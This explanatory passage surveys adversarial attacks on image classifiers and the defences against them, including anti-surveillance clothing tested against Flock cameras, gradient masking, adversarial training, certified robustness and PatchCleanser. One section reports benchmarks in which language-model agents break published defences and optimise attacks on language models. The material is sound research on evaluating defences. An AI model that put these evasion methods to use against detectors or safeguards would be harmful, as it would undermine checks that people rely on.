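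The number of runs also matters, because Flock's cameras make mistakes with ordinary cars too. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) reports that Roseville, California, found that its cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Misreading a plate isn't the same as missing a car, so this figure can't be used as the rate at which the cameras miss ordinary cars. If a camera missed one unwrapped car in ten, a single miss with the wrap on would be fairly weak evidence that the wrap works, whereas three misses in three runs would happen by chance only once in a thousand such tests.

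Accounts also differ on what the camera saves. Cluley and TechSpot say the car remains visible in the recording. If Swearingen is right that the camera doesn't save a photograph below 75% confidence, a successful disguise might leave nothing for an investigator to look at, which would be a much greater advantage than a missing database entry.

### What noRecognition's own tests measured

Most of the evidence for Swearingen's patterns is digital. In June 2026, two months before the demonstration, he told Wilmore that much of the work took place in simulation. His software takes a picture of a person in plain clothes, replaces the clothing with a generated pattern and checks whether the detector still finds them. If it does, the software adjusts the pattern and tests it again. Swearingen says nothing else in the picture changes, which is a fair way to isolate the pattern's effect on the model.

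He reports about 31 million such tests on eleven open-source models. According to TechSpot, these include software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon's police body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. The project's success on these models may not carry over to the companies' finished products, which may use different versions and thresholds and additional checks.

In Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says he can defeat any single model he has tested, but is still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once". Several articles reported that he had beaten all eleven models, but he doesn't claim that one shirt beats them all. The same transfer problem limited the laboratory clothing. Someone who passes several makes of camera would need one shirt that works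 against all of them.

Assodigitale's Italian article *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* gives second-hand figures from the project's website. The tests simulated printing and filming the patterns, and Swearingen had full access to the models' parameters. The best pattern evaded a detector extracted from a real camera in 148 of 240 cases (61.7%). Against YOLOv5, a public detector, the figure was 90%.

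Even when the attacker knew the detector's parameters and the test involved no real cloth or lens, the detector from the real camera still found the target in 92 of the 240 cases. The disguise therefore worked 61.7% of the time. As the earlier table shows, a disguise with that success rate evades detection in all of 100 frames in about 9% of attempts if the frames contain five independent groups. Some of the 240 cases may be much easier for the disguise than others, though, and a wearer who stayed in easy conditions would do better.

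Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private so that camera companies can't train their software on them. This makes sense if the patterns work, but it also prevents anyone else from checking them. His crowdfunding campaign had raised more than $40,000 by the time of the Fast Company article. Each piece of clothing it sells carries a pattern generated for one person, so a good result for one shirt wouldn't show how well another works. The public test was of a car, although TechCrunch's headline, *This ‘adversarial’ pattern can prevent surveillance cameras from detecting you* (2026), is about people.

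### Clothes already on sale

Several small companies sell patterned clothing as a defence against surveillance. Cap_able, an Italian studio, makes knitwear with computed patterns. Its founder, Rachele Didero, began the work in 2019 as a student in New York, according to the Mozilla Foundation. The company says versions of YOLO have misclassified its designs as animals or small figures. Urban Privacy, another brand, prints false faces on T-shirts and hoodies, and has an experimental coat with infrared lights around the hood to dazzle night-vision cameras. Digital Trends lists prices from €35 for an Urban Privacy T-shirt to €620 for a Cap_able hoodie.

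The claims for Cap_able's clothes rest mainly on the company's own tests with YOLO. The false faces, like those on Harvey's HyperFace fabric, don't hide the wearer's real one. The coat's infrared lights can affect only cameras that record infrared, so it may do nothing in daylight. This doesn't prove that the clothes fail, but buyers have little evidence that they work. ShinyShiny's *Rise of ‘AI camouflage’* (2026) reports that Jennifer Bell, a senior lecturer at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, told the Guardian that "none of these products are tried and tested".

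There has been at least one small outside test. For the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, a journalist walked past an Imou consumer security camera, first in ordinary clothes and then in each product. The camera messages its owner's phone when it detects a human. It sent no alert for four Yelo Pomelo products or for any AntiAI Clothing garment. The review includes Cap_able among the tested brands but gives no separate result for its clothes.

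This is better evidence than a company's own video, because the journalist used an ordinary product with its own software and began with a control. But the review doesn't report how many times she repeated each walk, or at what distances and angles. A missing alert could also have other causes, such as a pause between alerts.

The same garments failed when the journalist tested them against a program she had trained to recognize body poses, using a simple web tool from Google. Such a model detects the arrangement of the head, shoulders, elbows and other joints, many of which a shirt leaves visible. Reflectacles, glasses that block or reflect infrared light, also worked against only one of two systems. They prevented her iPhone from recognizing her face but did not stop the camera's alert.

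Schneier (2026), in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, worries that the clothing is "mostly security theater". He writes that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes. Sellers can't easily answer the second point, because an operator can update every camera overnight and the wearer has no way of knowing.

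Bell and Didero defend the clothes as a visible protest that starts a discussion about surveillance. A garment can do that without fooling any camera. The danger is that someone with a serious reason to avoid identification will buy it for protection.

### Tyres on Russian bombers

The best-known possible wartime case is much cruder than these patterns. In 2023, satellite pictures showed car tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian long-range bombers parked at Engels air base. Observers at first suggested the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones or change how they looked to heat sensors.

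In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, offered another explanation. She said, as an unclassified example, that tyres on a plane's wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognize the plane. This is plausible, because some missiles compare their camera's view with stored pictures of the target, and a row of tyres breaks up the outline and surface of a wing.

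The tyres are well documented, but their purpose and effect are unconfirmed. Russia has not published an explanation, and no public test shows a weapon missing an aircraft because of them. There is also no sign that anyone used a vision model to work out where to place the tyres, so they may be closer to ordinary camouflage than to an adversarial example. In June 2025 Ukraine released video of drones striking Russian bombers, some of which had tyres on their wings. Human operators guided many of those drones, so the strikes don't show whether tyres would confuse a weapon that relied on machine vision alone.

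## How far can training make a classifier resistant?

Training can make a classifier much harder to fool, but not immune. According to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), the most resistant network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, still gets about a quarter of them wrong under attack at a budget of 8/255. Researchers have claimed similar or better results for many other defences, but most of those claims did not hold up under stronger attacks.

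### Defences that hide the gradient

The best-known early failure is *defensive distillation*. Its inventors reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on one network from 95% to less than 0.5%. Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeat the explanation given at the time, that the method shrank the gradients that attackers follow by a factor of 10³⁰.

The method trains one network on plain labels, then a second on the first network's confidences. In both rounds, the software divides the network's raw scores, called logits, by a constant before converting them into confidences. The networks learn to produce larger logits to compensate. After training, the software stops dividing, so the logits are far too large and nearly every confidence is almost exactly 0 or 1.

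Suppose there are two classes, the constant is 20, and the correct class leads by 5 after the division. The gradient of the loss is then proportional to the confidence in the wrong class, which is about 0.007. Without the division, the lead is 100 and that confidence drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which makes the gradient practically useless to an attack that relies on it. But dividing every logit by 20 never changes which one is highest, so the network gives the same labels either way, and the same adversarial examples still fool it.

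Carlini and Wagner's attack defeated defensive distillation because it works directly on the logits. Researchers call this kind of failure *gradient masking*, where the defence makes the gradient useless to the attacker without removing the classifier's errors.

### Nine defences, then thirteen

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from papers accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers claimed that these defences resisted white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. They defeated six of these seven completely and one partly, while staying within the budgets in the original papers.

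They found three causes of masking and a remedy for each:

- Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding every colour to one of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero. The attacker runs the defence normally to get the network's answer, but computes the gradient as if the rounding had done nothing. This is accurate enough because the rounded picture is close to the original. Xu and colleagues later treated their printer and camera in the same way.
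- Other defences change the picture at random, for example by resizing it, so that each gradient is right for only one random draw. The attacker averages over many draws, using expectation over transformation (EOT), the method behind the 3D-printed turtle.
- A third group puts the picture through many rounds of calculation, and the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes on its way back through them. The attacker can search only among pictures that those rounds would leave unchanged, so the gradient no longer has to pass through them.

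Under these attacks, four of the seven defences had 0% accuracy, two had 5% and 9%, and one had 55%. These figures are for each method alone, although some of the original papers combined theirs with adversarial training. The two defences that didn't mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255, and the other kept 15% at half that budget.

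Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masking, each a violation of a simple rule. A one-step attack should never beat a many-step attack, and an attack without access to the parameters should never beat one with access. Random guessing within the budget shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses. A larger budget should make attacks more successful, and an unlimited one should let them succeed every time, since the attacker could then replace the whole picture. If a test breaks any of these rules, masking is probably blocking the attack. Passing all five is much weaker evidence that there is no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive, although it doesn't catch every case.

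The better safeguard is an *adaptive attack*, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. If a second network screens the pictures and rejects suspicious ones, for example, an adaptive attack tries to fool both networks at once. But people who invent a defence may not try very hard to break it. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more published defences, and *AutoDojo* (2026) points out that the original papers had already used adaptive evaluation. A defence can therefore be breakable even if its paper reports an adaptive attack. The result doesn't show what share of all defences would fail, because Tramèr's team chose the thirteen as instructive examples.

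A defence can withstand many attacks and still be refuted by the next one, so failed attacks can't prove that it works. This is one reason for the interest in mathematical proofs, which the next section covers.

### AutoAttack

Defences were also hard to compare because each paper chose its own attacks and settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes how a 2019 checklist asked researchers to use adaptive attacks, try several different kinds, and check that each had run for long enough. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, met the last two demands with a fixed set of four attacks:

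1. a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and increases the ordinary training loss;
2. the same procedure aimed at particular wrong labels, with a different loss;
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
4. Square Attack, which changes random squares and needs no gradient.

A picture counts towards the robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. The loss in the second attack counters the trick behind defensive distillation, which is to scale up the logits. In its basic form, the loss divides the correct class's lead over the highest other logit by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 9 and the next two are 7 and 4, that is (9 − 7) / (9 − 4) = 0.4. If a defence multiplies every logit by 20, the result is still 0.4, so the attack gets a usable gradient.

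AutoAttack needs no tuning, and RobustBench, the main public ranking of resistant classifiers, uses it as its standard test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that researchers have run it on more than 50 models. AutoAttack combines four attacks, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out one of them, FAB, because it posed no threat to the networks tested there. AutoAttack's main weakness is that it doesn't change to suit the defence, so it can't replace an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence being tested.

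### Cleaning the picture with a diffusion model

*Purification* tries to remove the perturbation before the classifier receives the picture. In 2022 Weili Nie and colleagues proposed DiffPure, which adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation and then uses a diffusion model to remove both. The method needs no adversarial training and can protect an existing classifier, but it has to run many steps of calculation on every picture.

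DiffPure did very well against AutoAttack, but it combines two of the causes of masking identified in 2018, randomness and a long chain of calculations. In 2023 Lee and Kim retested it and similar methods using PGD with gradients averaged over many random draws. Purification still gave some protection, but robust accuracy was considerably lower than the original papers had reported. Lee and Kim recommended using this PGD attack instead of AutoAttack to test such defences.

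### The case of "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Gradient masking can still be mistaken for robustness, as a recent defence shows. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, without any adversarial training. With some adversarial training, the figures were 78% and 51%, which would both have been records.

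The small, constant movements of the human eye partly inspired the method. It gives the network four copies of each picture at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, each with random noise, small shifts and changes of contrast. It then takes a prediction from several layers of the network, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car often leaves the middle layers still classifying it as a dog. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions. It first adjusts the scores so that no layer or class can dominate, then takes, for example, the third-highest score for each class, so that a single layer with a very high score for the wrong class can't determine the result.

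Other evidence supported it. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan changed pictures to fool the network, the changes often looked to a person like the target class. They proposed that a model whose adversarial examples make sense to people will also be resistant.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the networks from the public code and attacked 100 test pictures from each collection at 8/255. The table shows the remaining accuracy as they strengthened the attack.

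| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Among the PGD attacks, the biggest drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 came from attacking a version that replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers, then using the resulting images against the original. CrossMax probably masks the gradient because it takes each class's score from one layer at a time, and which layer it uses changes with the picture. The next biggest drop, in the last row, came mostly from doing more of what had already worked.

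Existing checks would have revealed the problem. In one, the tester modifies the defended network so that an adversarial example certainly exists near every picture, then runs the original paper's attack on it. The attack found these examples only 60% of the time.

The refutation originally contained an error. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each change from the previous attack's output instead of from the original picture, so some perturbations were ten times the permitted size. Fort found the mistake, and Zhang and colleagues corrected it. They now recommend saving the final pictures and checking them with a separate program. They couldn't test the version with adversarial training because neither the networks nor the training code were public. Nobody has therefore directly refuted the claim of 78%, but it would need much stronger evidence now that the basic version has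 failed.

### AI agents that break defences

Zhang and colleagues write that breaking a defence no longer takes new ideas, only the thorough use of known ones. That makes the work a natural candidate for automation. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models can do it. They started with more than 600,000 papers and narrowed them to 46 whose defences they could run, in 51 versions. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, with code rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, and is counted as breaking the defence if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

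The agents had to get the defence running, obtain a gradient from it, try a one-step FGSM attack and then extend the attack to many steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences running and obtained usable gradients from 22. Its one-step attack worked on 13, and its many-step attack broke 11, or 21% of the total. Most failures happened before the attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. When an agent failed at the last step, the usual reason was masked gradients, which it never found a way around.

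Later the same year, the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) reported better results:

| Attacker | Research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best combination of agents | 37% | 87% |

Current models would probably do better than those tested, which are more than a year old. The score can't reach 100% because the collection includes adversarially trained networks, the best of which keep more than half of their accuracy under any known attack. The models might have seen published refutations of some of the defences during training, but giving an agent the refutation made little difference.

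In *Claudini* (2026), an AI agent repeatedly modified and tested programs for attacking language models until they outperformed more than 30 published methods. The paper doesn't cover image classifiers, but attacks on them have an equally simple score for an agent to improve. If agents become reliable at this, researchers who invent a defence could have it attacked thoroughly before publishing it, and would have much less excuse for weak tests.

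### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training has survived all this testing better than any other defence without a proof. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried it with FGSM. Mądry and colleagues gave it its usual form, in which training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over the training pictures x with their correct labels y, L is the loss, and δ can be any change within the budget. Adversarial training minimizes the loss on the version of each picture with the highest loss the budget allows, whereas ordinary training uses the unaltered pictures.

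Nobody can find the exact maximum for a deep network, so PGD supplies an approximate one. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training pictures, say 128.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run several steps of PGD on each picture to find a perturbation that raises its loss.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower the loss on the altered pictures, keeping the original labels.
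5. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones were made for a network that has since changed.

The last step makes this different from adding a fixed set of adversarial examples to the training data. A network can learn to handle that set and still be vulnerable to new examples.

Adversarial training takes much more computing time than ordinary training, which needs one gradient calculation per batch. With seven steps of PGD, adversarial training needs eight, so a job that took one day takes about eight days. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, adds that resistance may also require a much larger network, which increases the computing time further. In 2018 Athalye and colleagues noted that researchers had found adversarial training difficult on ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger. But Bunzel's comparison includes 30 resistant ImageNet networks.

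Training with one attack step instead of seven takes about two gradient calculations per batch, but it can fail abruptly through *catastrophic overfitting*. The network learns to resist the one-step attack specifically, often by curving the loss surface so that one long step doesn't find an effective perturbation, while PGD fools it almost every time. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a one-step method with added noise reached 22.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, close to the 23.8% from ten-step training. At 32/255 it scored 0%, compared with 4.1% for ten-step training.

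### Choosing between accuracy and resistance

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Tsipras and colleagues' argument about strong and weak clues would predict this, since a network that has to ignore fragile clues loses the information in them. In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues introduced TRADES, a version of adversarial training with a setting that controls how much accuracy to give up.

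They started by splitting a classifier's errors under attack into two groups. If it gets 10 of 100 pictures wrong without any attack, and an attacker can spoil another 30 that it had got right, its error rate under attack is 40%. The first 10 are ordinary mistakes, while the other 30 are pictures too close to a border between classes. TRADES penalizes the two separately by minimizing

L(x, y) + β·max over δ of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

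The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. In the second, f(x) is the network's list of confidences, and D measures how much that list changes when an attacker alters the picture. PGD looks for the perturbation that changes the confidences most, whether or not it makes the answer wrong. The second term trains the network to give the same answer for every perturbation within the budget. It doesn't use the correct label, so only the first term trains the network to give the right answer.

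The weight β sets how much stability under attack counts relative to accuracy. Suppose network A has an ordinary loss of 0.3 and its confidences change by 0.5 under attack, while network B has a higher loss of 0.6 but its confidences change by only 0.3. With β = 1, the totals are 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B, so training favours A, the more accurate network. With β = 6, the totals are 3.3 for A and 2.4 for B, so training favours B, the more stable one.

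### The best results so far

Bunzel collected the top networks on RobustBench in July 2026. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Pictures and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same network | Best clean accuracy of any network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
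| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the resistant network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary network. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can make it misclassify roughly another 18 in every 100. The ImageNet record of 62% is for half that budget, so it isn't directly comparable with the 75% on CIFAR-10.

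Comparing a resistant network with the best ordinary one exaggerates how much accuracy adversarial training loses, since the two also differ in design and sometimes in training data. Bunzel therefore compared each resistant network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. The average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. This made a difference on CIFAR-100, where the average loss for exact matches was 14.0 points.

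Some methods lose less accuracy on unaltered images. MixedNUTS, which combines a resistant classifier with an ordinary one, has the highest accuracy on these images of the 98 resistant networks for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only 4.3 points below the best ordinary network.

All four records in the table belong to MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that modifies a network after adversarial training. It flattens small variations in the network's internal values because attackers are thought to exploit them. A flattened value has no gradient, so the method could in principle mask gradients. Its results therefore depend more on careful adaptive testing than those of adversarial training alone. However, MeanSparse adds only a little resistance, and most of it comes from the adversarially trained network.

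### Would more computing close the gap?

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose quickly, from the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured in 2018 to 70.69% in 2023. *Auto-ART* (2026) still calls the 2023 result state of the art, but *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that the network ranks only fifth for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench. One of the networks above it came from Bartoldson and colleagues, who in 2024 trained many networks and fitted formulas, known as *scaling laws*, to describe how resistance depends on network size, the amount of training data and the quality of artificial training pictures. They found that earlier record holders had used their computing inefficiently. By balancing network size and data better, they beat the previous record with 20% less computing for training, and their best network reached about 74%.

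Their formulas also predict that robust accuracy will gradually level off at around 90%. They concluded that scaling up alone was not a practical way to improve much on their own result, and that perfect robust accuracy at this budget was impossible.

To find out why, they had a small group of people classify pictures that had fooled their best network. They estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some of the altered pictures no longer clearly showed the original object. In a picture only 32 pixels square, a change of 8/255 aimed at a resistant network can blur the difference between a cat and a dog. Such a picture isn't an adversarial example, since a person no longer reads it correctly, but it still counts as an error when the network is scored.

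A fair target for CIFAR-10 is therefore nearer 90% than 100%, which leaves the current record about 15 points short. The human estimate comes from a small number of people. The comparison also favours people in one respect, because the attacker computed the perturbations against a network and nobody can compute the worst perturbation for a person.

Progress since then has been slight. The record-setting MeanSparse network has the same design as Bartoldson's and scores one to two points higher. When Bunzel collected the results, the newest network on RobustBench still dated from 2024. This fits the prediction of slow growth, but another reason may be that fewer researchers are competing for the record.

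### Overfitting and unfamiliar changes

Adversarially trained networks also learn their training pictures too closely. Rice, Wong and Kolter reported in 2020 that robust accuracy on new pictures often peaks partway through training and then falls, while it keeps rising on the training pictures. Ordinary accuracy suffers much less. Stopping training early avoids the decline. More data reduces it, which fits Schmidt and colleagues' argument that resistance needs more data than ordinary accuracy does. The 2023 record for robust accuracy came from adding pictures generated by a diffusion model to the training data.

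A more serious limit is that a network becomes resistant mainly to the changes it trained on. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on L∞ perturbations gives limited protection against changes measured in other ways. Suppose a network is trained on CIFAR-10 pictures in which each colour value shifts by at most 8. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 is a smaller change in L2 size than shifting every value by 8, but it is about 32 times the L∞ limit, so training never included it. *Auto-ART* found that testing with several measures of size reveals weaknesses that testing with one misses.

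Larger changes of the familiar kind are a problem too. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, a small network trained with ten steps of PGD had the following robust accuracy on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.0% |
| 12/255 | 33.3% |
| 16/255 | 22.3% |
| 32/255 | 11.5% |

The last figure is hardly better than the 10% that a classifier would score by giving every picture the same label. A printed patch or patterned jumper can change colour values by far more than 32 steps, though only in part of the picture. The records on RobustBench therefore provide very little evidence of how one would affect a camera's software.

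## Can resistance be proved?

Resistance can be proved, but only for particular pictures and small, exactly defined changes. A *certificate* is a proof that no change within a stated limit alters a classifier's answer for a given picture. It also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as long as they stay within that limit.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, show a handwritten 8 that a small network still classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. But an exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network classify it as a 2.

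A certificate shows that a classifier's answer won't change if the picture is altered within a set limit, but that answer may still be wrong. A classifier that labels everything "cat" would get a certificate for every picture, whatever the limit. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right and for which the proof succeeds. This can't be higher than accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out. If the classifier gets 65 of 100 pictures right under every attack tried, but only 50 of those have certificates, the other 15 may be safe, or a better attack may change their labels.

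Each certificate also covers only one kind of change. A proof about faint changes to the whole picture does not cover a patch or a rotation. Certified accuracy can be measured only on pictures whose correct labels are known, so it is an estimate of how well a system will do on new pictures, not a guarantee that it will classify any particular one correctly.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* turns any classifier into one with certificates for changes of limited L2 size. The software adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change with an L2 size below

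R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

To see why, think of the noisy copies as a cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who changes the picture by δ moves the whole cloud by a distance ‖δ‖. In the worst case, all the copies with a different answer lie in the direction of the move, behind a flat border at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original picture. After the move, the share of copies that still get the original answer is

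Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half until ‖δ‖ equals R, when the centre of the cloud reaches the border. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for networks of any size. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, for colour values between 0 and 1. This covers any change to a single colour value, or a change of 29 steps out of 255 to each of 100 values. But if the attacker spreads the change evenly over all 150,528 values of a picture 224 pixels square, it covers only about 0.8/255 per value (1.16/√150,528). This is about a tenth of the usual limit of 8/255 and less than the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

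Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the software estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the most common answer and another 100,000 to find a cautious lower estimate of p. This left at most a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong, and took about 110 seconds for each ImageNet picture. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower estimate is only 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Getting an answer without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, although the software gave no answer for 12% of pictures.

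More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture. The table shows this for networks that Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy pictures and tested on 500 pictures from ImageNet.

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 44% | 12% |

Recent work has concentrated on reducing computing time. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise by treating the network as linear near the picture, and claims to be almost ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports that methods using diffusion models still have the highest certified accuracy on ImageNet, but that its own method is 9 to 12 times faster.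 Its tests use radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, so the gain in speed has not extended certificates to larger changes.

### Bound propagation

*Bound propagation* suits limits on L∞ size and involves no random sampling. The software starts with the range that each colour value can take, such as 92 to 108 for a value of 100 and a budget of 8. It then calculates the possible range of every number in the next layer, and continues layer by layer to the logits. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer.

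Gowal and colleagues used the simplest version, which describes each range by its midpoint μ and half its width r. A layer that multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b changes these to

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W|r

where |W| means the weights without their minus signs. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The ranges the software produces are guaranteed to contain the true ones, but they are often far too wide, because the calculation ignores how the numbers in a layer depend on one another. Suppose a value x lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One unit in the network computes 2x, another computes x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always x, so it lies between 0.4 and 0.6. But the software uses only the two separate ranges, 0.8 to 1.2 and 0.4 to 0.6, and gets a range of 0.2 to 0.8, which is three times too wide.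 If ten successive layers each widened the range this much, the final range would be about 59,000 times too wide and couldn't be used to prove anything.

Training can reduce the problem. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on the worst logits the ranges allowed and gradually raised the budget from zero, so the networks learned weights that kept the ranges narrow. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) describes a refinement by Zhang and colleagues, who found the ranges too loose early in training and mixed in tighter ones.

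Gowal and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 32% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 pixels square, they reached only 6% at 1/255, although guessing would score 0.1%. Researchers still usually test on small pictures. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, from June 2026, uses handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. It checks its networks with a slower program that computes tighter bounds and splits difficult cases into smaller ones.

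### Certificates against patches

These limits are far too small to cover patches. Changing every colour value in a 32-by-32-pixel square by half the full range gives an L2 size of about 28, or 24 times the radius in the smoothing example. Patch certificates instead cover any change the attacker makes within an area of limited size.

The best-known method is from Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*. It covers parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that at least one of them must hide the whole patch wherever it is. For a patch of 32 by 32 pixels in a picture 224 pixels square, about 2% of the area, the standard setting gives 36 overlapping masks, each 64 pixels square. PatchCleanser then works as follows:

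1. Apply each mask in turn and classify the 36 masked pictures. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they disagree, take each mask that led to a minority answer, leave it in place and add each of the 36 masks as a second one. If all the answers now agree with the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer from the first round.

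To certify a picture, PatchCleanser runs the classifier on the unaltered version with every possible pair of masks, which takes 666 runs if a mask can also pair with itself. If the classifier gives the correct label every time, no single patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label.

Suppose a picture of a dog passes, and an attacker adds a patch to make the classifier answer "cat". One of the 36 masks hides the whole patch, which leaves the same masked picture as before the attack, so the classifier still answers "dog". The first-round answers therefore can't all be "cat". If "cat" is a minority answer, it fails the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and changes the answer back to "dog". If "cat" is the majority answer, "dog" is a minority answer, and it passes the second round because the patch is already hidden and the classifier was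 right under every pair of masks. PatchCleanser returns "dog" in every case.

On ImageNet, the best version had a certified accuracy of 62.1% against a 2% patch, compared with 26.0% for the best earlier method. It classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than one percentage point below the same network without the defence. Certified accuracy falls as the patch grows:

| Size of the square patch | Certified accuracy |
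|---|---|
| 1% of the picture | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 × 64 pixels) | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 × 112 pixels) | 20.5% |

The defender has to assume a maximum patch size and shape, and the proof doesn't hold if the real patch is larger. Allowing for more shapes or more patches also lowers certified accuracy. In a test on 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% against any rectangle of that area and 45.8% against two such squares.

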